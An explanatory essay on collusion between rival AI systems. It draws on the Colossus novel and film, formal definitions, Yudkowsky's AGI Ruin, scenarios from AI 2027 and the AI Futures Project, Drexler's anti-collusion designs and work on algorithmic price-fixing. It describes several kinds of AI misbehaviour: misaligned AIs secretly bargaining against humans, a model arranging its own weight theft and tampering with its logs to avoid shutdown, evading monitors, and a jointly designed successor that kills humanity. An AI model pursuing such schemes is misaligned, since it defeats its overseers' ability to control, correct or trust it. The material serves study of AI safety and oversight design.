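# Collusion between rival AI systems, and how it could be prevented

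## What collusion between rival AI systems means, and the story of Colossus

Collusion between AI systems is cooperation that harms the people they work for or third parties, and that their overseers do not want. Economists and lawyers have long used the word for firms that fix prices or rig bids. AI safety researchers now apply it to software that trades, negotiates, writes code or monitors other software. Collusion between rival systems, whose owners compete or are enemies, is a special case because the owners count on the rivalry to protect them. A company does not expect its own software to cheat it with help from a competitor's software, and a state does not expect its missile computer to cooperate with the enemy's.

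The British novelist D. F. Jones worked this idea through in *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970).

### Colossus and Guardian

In both versions, the American government hands its nuclear arsenal to Colossus, a computer designed by Charles Forbin and housed inside the Rocky Mountains. The designers have sealed it so that nobody, including them, can interfere with it. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel as saying that "no human being can touch Colossus". Almost at once, Colossus reports that another system exists. The Soviet Union has built a counterpart, Guardian, and American intelligence had seen hints of it at best. The machines ask for a link, and both governments agree.

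In the film, the two computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour, according to the dialogue reproduced in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*. Within a few hours of studying the printouts, Forbin finds physics that is new to him. The exchange then moves into what USC's *Colossus*, an essay on the film, calls an "intersystem language" that only the two machines understand.

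Leaders on both sides fear for their military secrets and agree to cut the link. Both machines demand that it be restored, the leaders refuse, and each machine fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the governments give in and Colossus shoots down the missile bound for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the machines destroy both missiles once the leaders submit, though the explosions kill thousands. The humans never regain control. The computers have Guardian's designer killed and discover a plan to disable the warheads, and Colossus announces that it will rule a world without war.

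Summaries disagree about what happens to Guardian in the film. In the USC essay, Colossus destroys the Soviet machine shortly after the two merge their data banks. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes an ending with both computers in charge as a single entity. Sci-fi Interfaces also reports a merger, after which the machine calls itself Unity, and the synopsis in TCM's *The Forbin Project* describes the computers as "now working together" when they order the designer's execution. The merger is the better supported reading, and it makes the film a story about a coalition rather than about one machine defeating another and taking everything.

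### Five conditions for a coalition

The plot depends on five things, any of which could have failed.

1. The systems know of each other. Colossus monitors the world's electronic communications through more than 100,000 sensors and other devices, and finds Guardian before Washington has worked out what the Soviet project is.
2. They have a channel. The governments provide it themselves and lose the ability to follow it within hours. Nobody hides the link; the traffic is simply too fast and too strange to read.
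3. They share an interest that their operators lack. Both machines exist to keep the peace, as University of Sydney's *Colossus 1970* (2022) points out. The governments want peace too, but they also want to keep their secrets and their command, and the machines have no stake in either.
4. They can rely on each other. The story gives this the least attention. Each machine has just fired on the other's country, and either could have used the link to look for the other's weak points. The film gets around the difficulty by merging them, since a single machine has no partner that could betray it.
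5. They can act without anyone stopping them. Both hold missiles and neither has an off switch. Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the film believable and makes one major exception for this: engineers would hardly build such a machine so that nobody could unplug it.

The list agrees fairly well with what economists have found about human cartels, though a novel is not evidence about real machines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the conditions that make collusion easy: a small set of actors who deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other, high stakes with clear mutual gains, a way to detect and punish cheats within the group, and weak outside monitoring. The paper also includes barriers that keep newcomers out, which have no counterpart in the story because there is no third machine. The larger difference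 is that a cartel can do without a communication channel if its members can watch what the others do.

### The vocabulary

Colossus is a single machine, but many copies of a present-day AI system can run at once, so we need separate terms for the system and its copies. A *model* is a trained AI system, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. An *agent* is a copy of a model that someone has set to pursue a task by taking actions, often with tools and little supervision. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, and the *operator* is the company, state or person on whose behalf the agent acts. In the story, the American state is more or less both developer and operator. In commerce they can be different parties, and two rival shops may each run an agent on the same developer's model, which makes the agents near enough copies of each other.

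*Cooperation* here means acting together for joint benefit, whether or not the operators want it, and collusion is cooperation that is harmful and unwanted. Collusion is *explicit* when the parties communicate an agreement to each other. Idowu and colleagues give secret meetings and written agreements as the human examples, and two pricing agents would do the same by exchanging messages and settling on ten dollars. Collusion is *tacit* when the parties don't communicate and each responds to what it sees the other do. For example, both agents might stay at ten dollars because each has learned that the other responds to a price cut with its own. The published prices then serve as the channel, so the second condition on the list is easier to meet than the film suggests.

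### A definition in symbols

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out to define collusion for learning agents in general, where earlier work had dealt with narrow settings. Their framework is the partially observable stochastic game, a game in which the situation changes with the players' moves and partly by chance, and in which each player sees only some of it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, put the utility-based idea in two lines. Let C be the group under suspicion. Let π stand for how all the agents behave at first, and π′ for how they behave once the group coordinates. Write Uᵢ(π) for the utility of agent i, the total reward it can expect, when everyone behaves according to π. The group colludes if

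Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every agent j in C, and

Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every agent i outside C.

Under this definition, everyone in the group gains from the change and everyone else loses. Zeng and Rudzicz apply it to cases including a four-player bluffing game. Two of the players get a private channel, promise never to challenge each other's bluffs, and target the other two.

The inequalities apply whether or not the agents exchange messages, so they cover tacit collusion as well as explicit. To use them, someone has to know every party's utility and fix the starting point π, and neither is obvious outside a game. The utility of a pricing agent might be the score it was trained on or its operator's profit, and these can differ. Someone also has to decide who counts as a party. Two agents that jointly raise prices benefit both their operators and hurt the customers, so the customers have to be included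 for the second line to capture the harm. Colossus and Guardian hurt their own operators, the two governments, so in that case the governments have to be included. Requiring "every agent outside" to lose seems too strict for markets, because a third seller may profit from a price-fixing pair by selling just below their price. For most purposes it should be enough that some outsider loses.

### Whose interest is the measure

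*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a deeper problem, which is that the same act can be cooperation or collusion depending on whose interests are the measure. A company might distrust one of its agents and set a second AI to monitor it. If the distrusted agent tries to break into the company's datacentre, the monitor notices and passes the case to a human auditor, and the company shuts the agent down. For the company, this is the cooperation it wanted. But by the measure of the distrusted agent's interests, the monitor and the auditor have coordinated and are better off for it, while the agent, which is outside their group, is worse off. Both inequalities hold, so the pair has colluded against the agent.

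The post concludes that there is no neutral notion of collusion. It cites with approval *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, which defines collusion as undesirable cooperation. One commenter disagrees and proposes a cleaner test, based on the dictionary definition of collusion as a secret agreement. Under this test, agents that hide their message board are colluding, while those willing to tell an outsider what they are doing are cooperating. A reply grants that the test has practical merit, because the frightening kinds of coordination would mostly have to be secret as long as humans are more powerful than AI systems.

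Defining collusion by secrecy, however, excludes too many cases. Tacit colluders have no agreement to hide, and Colossus and Guardian made their demands openly. A real incident in 2026 raised the same difficulty. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, confined to sealed-off test environments, exploited a software flaw to build unintended and unmonitored channels, which they used to coordinate attacks on third parties. The LessWrong discussion quotes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood that found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to evade human detection. People still called it collusion, and it is hard to say they were misusing the word.

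Harm to outsiders is not enough to make cooperation collusion either. Another commenter points out that two friends who improve a business plan together leave the business's competitors worse off, and that society treats this as fair competition. This is why the opening definition requires both that collusion harm someone and that those responsible for oversight not want it. Collusion is therefore relative to a particular party's interests, and any claim of collusion has to name that party.

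### Why a shared interest is not enough

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard way to show a problem that would-be colluders face. In this example, two rival sellers, A and B, are each represented by an agent. The agents set their prices once, simultaneously, and neither can make a binding commitment beforehand. The profits below are invented for illustration, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps its price high | B cuts its price |
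|---|---|---|
| A keeps its price high | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts its price | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its price high, A earns 3 by doing the same and 5 by cutting its price, because a cut takes all of B's customers. If B cuts, A earns nothing by staying high and 1 by cutting too. Whatever B does, A earns more by cutting. The same is true for B, so both cut and each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had kept their prices high.

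This is good for the customers. The lower right cell is what economists mean by competition. The price there is the *competitive price*, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The upper left cell is the cartel, which game theorists call cooperation between the two players but which is collusion from the customers' point of view. Moving from competition to the cartel raises each seller's profit from 1 to 3 at the customers' expense. This is the inequality in the previous definition, with the customers counted as a party.

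Talking does not help much either, because B can promise a high price and then cut it, and A knows this. The sellers know of each other, may have a channel, and plainly share an interest, but the arrangement fails because it lacks the fourth condition, reliance. Repeated dealing changes the incentives, because a seller that cuts its price today may lose out later. In a single round with no means of commitment, however, each seller has a strong incentive to betray the other, which benefits the people whom collusion would hurt.

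### One owner, competing companies, rival states

How reliable that pull is depends on who owns the agents. When one operator runs all of them, there may be little or none of it, because the agents work on the same task and share in its success. This was true of OpenAI's agents and of those in *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which put secret channels into teams of agents with a joint task and measured the collusion that followed. Developers also train agents to coordinate on large coding jobs, as the LessWrong post stresses, and that training probably has some effect on how they behave. However, a single owner can in principle read every log and switch off every agent.

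When the AI systems belong to competing companies, no single operator controls both sides. Collusion can harm either an operator or its customers. A purchasing agent might betray its own operator by not bargaining hard with the supplier's agent, and that operator has every reason to look for the problem. But if the agents keep prices up, both operators profit while customers pay more, so an operator may not look very hard for the collusion.

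Jones imagined collusion between the AI systems of rival states. Both states stand to lose from it, so both have a strong motive to prevent it, but no regulator oversees them and secrecy keeps outsiders from testing their systems. The evidence therefore usually comes from agents with a single owner or from simulated markets, and it generalizes poorly to rival states. Agents that help their teammates on a shared task have shown that they can coordinate, which is relevant to what two defence computers might be capable of, but is very little evidence of whether two systems with opposed instructions would try to collude.

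## The view that rival AIs would side with each other

Some AI safety researchers expect rivalry between AI systems to stop protecting people once the systems become capable enough. They argue that two capable AIs, each with goals its operator doesn't share, could get more by cooperating and splitting the gains than by serving their operators or fighting each other. They don't expect the AIs to feel loyalty to each other.

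Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this argument in two short paragraphs of *AGI Ruin* (2022). *AGI Ruin* is a long list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any mental work a human can.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky criticizes the proposal to make AI safer by having one AI check another's work. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs nanosystems, which are machines on the scale of molecules. The operators can't judge the designs themselves, so they rely on a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to reject anything dangerous.

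If the checker rejects a design that would let the designer take over, the humans stay in charge and the checker gets very few paperclips. If it approves the design, the designer could reward it with half the universe. But the designer would only have to give the reward after the approval, when it no longer needs the checker. The checker therefore has no reason to trust a bare promise, much like the two sellers in the prisoner's dilemma.

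Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent designer could "logically commit" to sharing with any agent that lets its designs through. A sufficiently intelligent checker could verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, or about what that code probably is. The designer doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips, because it can offer half the universe, which is useful for almost any goal. The two might not need to exchange messages.

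The argument has five premises, some of which come from other parts of the list.

1. Each AI has goals that its operators did not intend. Yudkowsky thinks no known training method can reliably aim an AI's goals at particular things in the world, and that accepting shutdown goes against the way goal-directed agents reason.
2. Humans can't check the work themselves. An AI whose plans they could follow in full would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.
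3. The AIs can divide the prize, and a share of it is worth more to each than whatever it gets by doing its job.
4. Each AI can tell whether the other is bound to keep its side of the deal.
5. Humans can't take part on the same terms, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. (A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task.)

Yudkowsky concludes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals, and thinks the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

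The fourth premise is the least familiar, and Yudkowsky offers a way around it for readers who distrust the decision theory. The designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, written so that a superhuman checker can see that the new system will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker then doesn't have to trust the designer to keep the deal, because the new superintelligence will enforce it.

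The argument shows that a group of agents can behave as one, but not that it will. Yudkowsky supports the stronger claim only by calling the outcome natural and obvious. Twelve of the twenty superintelligences might do better by cutting out the other eight, or one might side with the humans if they offered it a larger share. These outcomes may be less likely, but he doesn't argue that they are. His worked example also involves two AIs that serve the same operators, while his general claim includes AIs with rival owners, who have strong reasons to keep their AIs' code from each other.

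He also limits the claim to very capable systems, and says explicitly that human-level minds could not verify such commitments. So if present-day agents fail to reach these deals, that is only weak evidence against his claim.

### Two AIs negotiate a treaty

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea in *AI 2027*, a dated scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developer tried to give it. OpenBrain's researchers find strong but circumstantial evidence of this. In the scenario's "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, with DeepCent only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for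 Agent-4. OpenBrain has three older models monitor Agent-5, but two of them are obsolete and the third is Agent-4 itself.

By 2028, only the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same given the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, so they aren't automatically allies, but they agree to help each other against the humans. Each warns its own country's military about the terrifying weapons the other country is building, and gains control over factories and weapons as a result.

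In 2029, the two countries make peace. The AIs propose the central term: both countries will replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to care about the flourishing of both nations. The two AIs design it together, and international monitors watch the replacement. Neither government ever learns that the treaty was a bargain between the AIs. Consensus-1 has the distorted goals of its two designers. It waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

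*AI 2027* says only that the AIs side with each other because they didn't want to have to fight, but an earlier passage suggests a reason. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose only a tiny fraction of the universe by starting to colonise space a few years late, while a reckless move could lose it everything. A war with another superhuman AI would be reckless. This reasoning seems more convincing for DeepCent-2 than for Agent-5, which is well ahead and might have won outright by waiting.

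With a joint successor, neither AI has to believe the other's promises, since each helps to write the successor's goals and can watch the other side's chips switch over. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, along with all of its adversary's. Hiding a datacentre is also risky, because the new AI would soon be using the cheat's own infrastructure to search for it. The scheme is close to Yudkowsky's hidden superintelligence, on the scale of two countries. It requires someone to know how to build an AI that reliably has the goals its designers chose, which the authors say is impossible today.

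The other ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain slows down, also contains a secret bargain. The Americans shut Agent-4 down and eventually build Safer-4, which is on their side. Without China's knowledge, DeepCent-2 asks what Safer-4 will offer for its help. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 describes the result to Beijing as an ordinary peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

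### A stolen model and its host

In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version of this scenario. It is credited to "Steven", who wrote it with heavy involvement from Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two main changes to the assumptions of *AI 2027* are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

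Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. It could copy itself out of the datacentre, but it would then have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. Chinese hackers often try to steal models' *weights*, the numbers that let anyone who has them run a trained model. Agent-4 lets the next attempt succeed and covers the hackers' tracks. DeepCent gives a copy of Agent-4 to its own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, gets around DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and decides to cooperate with it.

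In the author's words, each model would ideally "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". They deal with this through something like a corporate merger, which spreads hundreds of thousands of copies of both models through all of DeepCent's work. Neither can seize power without the other, and without the alliance each would probably end up powerless next to the United States. The two models are also related, because DeepCent made Deep-1 by retraining stolen weights of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model. The author doesn't rely on this, but a merger might be harder for two models with nothing in common.

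One AI in the story, Elara-3 from the competitor Elaris Labs, does not side with the others. The US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against the humans. Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but by then Agent-4 has a foothold abroad. It releases its weights publicly, and more than a dozen countries start to run it.

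In late 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 (the upgraded Deep-1) estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. They expect to lose their edge soon, because the Americans have more computing power and are using it to improve Elara-3. They contact Elara-3, point to the conventional and biological weapons they now control, and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. After negotiation, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 holds the last 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

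Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain a lot from the deal. If they value space in proportion to how much of it they control, a fight is worth about 10 per cent of the universe to them and the deal is worth 75. Elara-3's acceptance is harder to explain. If it valued space in the same way and war did no damage, it should refuse, because it could expect up to 90 per cent from fighting and only 25 from the deal. In the scenario, it accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and because it is risk-averse, like the people it represents. As an invented example, suppose the Americans think a quarter of space is 95 per cent as good as all of it. They would then prefer a certain quarter to a 90 per cent chance of everything. The deal therefore depends on one side caring much more than the other about the damage and the risk.

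Elara-3 reports the entire discussion to the White House, which decides to go ahead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about a treaty on AI arms control but leave out the division of space. The three AIs then design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce both the public treaty and the secret one. Washington knows the terms and has agreed to them, so this is collusion only from Beijing's point of view. The Chinese government doesn't learn that Deep-2 has betrayed it until it is losing power.

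| | AIs that bargain | What the governments know | What humans end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two misaligned | Neither knows of the bargain | Almost everyone dies in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One aligned, one misaligned | Washington knows everything, Beijing only the public treaty | Earth and most of space, under American leadership |
| AI Futures Project | One aligned, two misaligned | Washington knows everything, the others only the public treaty | Earth and a quarter of space, under American leadership |

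Humans survive in the two endings where an aligned AI negotiates for them, and they get more when that AI has the stronger position. This departs from Yudkowsky's fifth premise. The Americans can't read a superintelligence's code either, but they take part in the deal through an AI that tells them the truth and can negotiate with the other AIs as an equal. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that nobody will have such an AI.

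### The authors' doubts

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the forecasting in *AI 2027* "an impossible task", like predicting the course of a third world war. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on feedback from more than 100 people. Their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the scenario's bargains between AIs all come after that point. There they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that they don't know when AGI will arrive, and that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, with median estimates somewhat later.

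Steven thinks the second scenario is the most likely outcome given its starting assumptions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland broadly agree that it is at least plausible. But he also thinks the final deal could just as well have collapsed into world war, and he wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. He was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it enforced a treaty on behalf of many nations, but both ran into problems. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario, and says he doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination.

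Kokotajlo's comment, published with the AI Futures Project scenario, is friendly but reserved. He finds the upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a world war. By the arithmetic above, racing would be the better choice for a side that didn't mind the risk. He also says that he hadn't thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating in these circumstances until he read the scenario. This is surprising, because two misaligned AIs cooperate in the race ending of *AI 2027*, though *AI 2027* covers their negotiation in only a sentence.

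The scenarios show how the claim could come true, but they are not evidence that it will. They also aren't independent predictions, since the same small group worked on both and the second borrows its ending from the first. Detail can also make a story feel more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. The general view could still be right, because it requires only one path to a bargain, and there may be many. The scenarios are useful because writing them requires specifying who offers what to whom, and why the other party accepts.

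### What the view depends on

The view requires at least two leading AIs to have goals their operators would reject, and to want things they can divide. For example, an AI that wants to make staples and one that wants to make paperclips could split the universe's raw material, but an AI whose main goal was for its own country to win would have little to trade. The argument rests on self-interest, so it doesn't require AIs to favour their own kind. If experiments show peer-preservation, in which a model acts against its instructions to keep another from being shut down, that would be an additional reason for AIs to cooperate.

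Each AI also has to prefer the bargain to both serving its operator loyally and fighting. This is plausible for an AI that expects its operator to shut it down, as Agent-4 does, and less so for one that is comfortably ahead. Each AI also needs some assurance that the other will keep the bargain. For Yudkowsky, this comes from reasoning about code, an idea related to what game theorists call program equilibrium. In the scenarios, it comes from mutual dependence and a jointly built successor. The main objections concern whether AIs with rival owners could verify or enforce such a bargain.

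Finally, the bargain can succeed only if the operators don't discover it while they can still stop it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it decides against one because humans could probably still shut it down.

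## Three other views of where the danger lies

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, agrees with Yudkowsky that people shouldn't simply trust an AI smarter than they are. But he thinks it's a mistake to conclude that several such AIs would act as one, and that this mistake has done harm by drawing researchers away from safety methods in which AIs check each other. He made his case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2022. He restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he says that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

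### Collusion as a design problem

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that have to take part | Few | Many |
| If one system defects | The plan can still work | The plan fails |
| Likeness of the systems | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
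| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions in view | Made once, mostly out of view |
| Knowledge of the situation | All of them know all of this | They lack the facts they would need to plan |

He thinks designers can create the conditions in the right-hand column, and would mostly want to anyway. Someone who wants a reliable answer to a hard question would ask several different systems for proposals, have others look for faults, and use fixed models that treat each question as new. A model that remembers nothing from the last question can't return a favour or punish a betrayal, so it is in the same position as the two sellers who set their prices only once.

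The 2025 version extends this to large projects. Competing models propose plans, and humans choose one with advice from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor the budget and milestones and report to humans. Drexler calls this an "agency architecture" and compares it to how large human organisations already work.

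Drexler thinks many AIs are safer than one because any member of a group can make its plot fail. In an invented example, eight critics examine a sabotaged plan, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If those chances are independent, all eight fail to expose it only about 6 per cent of the time, so the operators don't need any critic to be fully trustworthy. But if the critics are copies that always decide alike, eight are no better than one, and the plan gets through 70 per cent of the time. Drexler accepts this and says that designers should sometimes treat copies as a single source of information.

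Yudkowsky's reply builds on his argument in *AGI Ruin* that very capable systems could estimate how likely other AIs are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough, so limiting communication between them wouldn't prevent collusion. Giving the AIs opposed goals might, but Yudkowsky thinks the goals would have to be exact opposites, and that present training methods can't control goals that precisely. Ordinary rivalry isn't enough, because the staple and paperclip AIs would both still prefer a deal to being shut down.

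Drexler answered that ruling out a promising approach to safety requires something close to a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities are far from that. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody would produce a formal proof and that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to stop a much stronger system from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, to build strong physical defences before the stronger systems arrive.

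Yudkowsky would rather build a single AI that thinks about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if the AI starts to think about minds. AIs that are supposed to catch each other's deceptions have to think about deception, which he considers more dangerous. By this point, the two men disagreed more about whether moderately capable systems could do enough to matter than about whether designers can prevent them from colluding.

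Drexler's argument is logically stronger, because a single arrangement that prevents collusion would disprove the claim that collusion is inevitable. But developers would have to build that arrangement, and some of the conditions look hard to meet. Developers train most large language models on much the same text, and companies want to connect them to the internet. Responding to Drexler in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that very few researchers have tested whether safety schemes of this kind resist collusion. They add that an overseer could fail without colluding, if it scores better by reporting what a human expects to see than by reporting what the other agent did.

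Drexler's proposal also assumes that someone can choose the systems, limit their communication channels and clear their memories. A company can do this with its own agents, and a state can do it with its own defence systems, but nobody can do it with the agents of several competing companies.

### Higher prices without a plot

A market with three sellers meets several of the conditions that Drexler says help collusion. There are few participants, they set prices repeatedly, and each can see what the others charge. Their agents may also run on the same model. One condition favours the customers, because a single seller can ruin the arrangement by cutting its price.

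Competition economists and authorities worry that agents in such a market could keep prices high even if they had no hostility towards humans and no goal their operators would reject. Suppose that two agents face the profits from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but now set prices every day, each instructed to maximise its seller's long-run profit. While both prices stay high, each seller earns 3 a day. If one agent cuts its price, its seller earns 5 on the first day. If the other agent then cuts too and keeps its price low, each seller earns 1 a day from then on. Compared with keeping its price high, the first seller to cut gains 2 on the first day but loses 2 on every later day, so it is worse off overall from the third day.

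An agent could discover this by trial and error or work it out in advance. Either way, it would leave its price high and would be doing what its operator asked. Fast software strengthens the effect, because a price cut wins customers only until the rival's agent responds, which could be within minutes.

The harder step is getting to the high price. If both sellers start at the competitive price, the first to raise its price earns nothing until the other follows. Human cartels can agree by phone to raise prices together. Agents that don't communicate would have to stumble on the high price while experimenting, or one would have to accept a loss in the hope that the other understands the signal. Economists disagree about how often agents would reach high prices this way outside simplified markets.

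The UK's Competition and Markets Authority sets out the official concern in the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026). It uses four scenarios from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

1. Rival businesses agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two sellers of posters on Amazon did this with pricing software.
2. Rivals use the same algorithm or data service, which passes sensitive information between them or recommends prices to all of them. The service can sustain high prices even if the rivals never make an explicit agreement.
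3. Each business uses software that reacts predictably to the market, for example by following a price leader and punishing anyone who undercuts. The businesses don't have to communicate.
4. Advanced AI systems with instructions to maximise profit learn to coordinate, although no human intended it.

The authorities know the first scenario well. The fourth is the hardest for them, because they are used to looking for an agreement between people. The OECD (2017), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, asked whether authorities should revise the concepts of agreement and tacit collusion. A more recent OECD paper says that authorities may have to examine how a company designed and supervised its system, rather than rely only on evidence of explicit intent.

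The practical case for this view is strong. Companies have used pricing algorithms for decades, and language models now make such tools cheap, so the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. Better alignment wouldn't remove it, because an agent perfectly loyal to the seller it works for would still have reason to keep prices high. Drexler's safeguards would work against the seller's interest, so someone else would have to insist on them.

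Sceptics reply that the same technology can make markets more competitive. The CMA itself says that pricing software can lower businesses' costs and make it easier for new sellers to enter, and that researchers haven't reached a consensus on algorithmic collusion. Experimental results conflict. In a small test by the consultancy Keystone, two competing agents settled at the competitive price. Customers may also have agents, and Hammond and colleagues discuss AI assistants that constantly search for better offers and switch their users between providers. They say this could cause financial instability, but it would also make a price cut more rewarding, because more customers would notice it at once.

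Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears could accept all of this and still regard high prices as a minor problem next to human extinction. The commercial view matters to that argument mainly because, if ordinary profit-seeking is enough for tacit collusion, a group of agents could be unsafe even without hostile goals.

### When rivals' systems fail to cooperate

The views so far treat cooperation between rival AIs as the danger. Hammond and his co-authors, more than 40 researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, think that too little cooperation can be just as serious. They sort the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' goals match. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and in *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The third kind of failure, *collusion*, is cooperation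 that people don't want.

They use "conflict" broadly, for any result where one agent could be better off without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. The two sellers' price cuts would count too, if people had wanted the sellers to cooperate.

To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The first learned to move right for an emergency vehicle and the second to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. The researchers expect problems like this to shrink as AIs get better at communicating.

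They are less optimistic about conflict. In one study they cite, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In another, agents controlled eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start. Both studies are simulations from 2024, so they are weak evidence about how current models would behave in a real crisis.

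The stronger argument is theoretical. In a negotiation, neither side knows exactly what the other would accept. A larger demand brings more if the other side agrees, but is also more likely to be refused. Two negotiators who both judge this risk sensibly will sometimes make incompatible demands and miss a deal that would have suited them both. A lack of trust can have the same effect. The paper mentions the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power, and Russia had no convincing way to promise that it wouldn't use that power later. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically solve either problem, because both come from the parties' incentives. Loyalty doesn't either, since two agents could serve their own governments faithfully and still end up in a war that neither government wanted.

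This is why Hammond and colleagues want AIs that can make peace. To do so, an agent must be able to make a *credible commitment*, binding itself to a course of action in a way that others believe. Software may have advantages over people here. An AI could look at a secret to verify a claim and then reliably erase it from its memory. Other agents could read its code or run it in a test to see what it would do. Most of this is still theory, and they say mutual code-reading has yet to find practical applications.

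They also call the ability to commit "dual-use", and worry mainly about threats. Ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee that the victim will get their files back after paying, and an automatic promise of retaliation can start a war by mistake. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.

The same ability could help colluders, since credible commitments would let the sellers in the prisoner's dilemma rely on each other. Another suggested route to peace has a similar drawback. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so cooperating is the best way to get cooperation. This could prevent a fight between two similar agents, but it could also lead two rival shops' agents to set the same high price in a single round, without messages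 or threats of retaliation.

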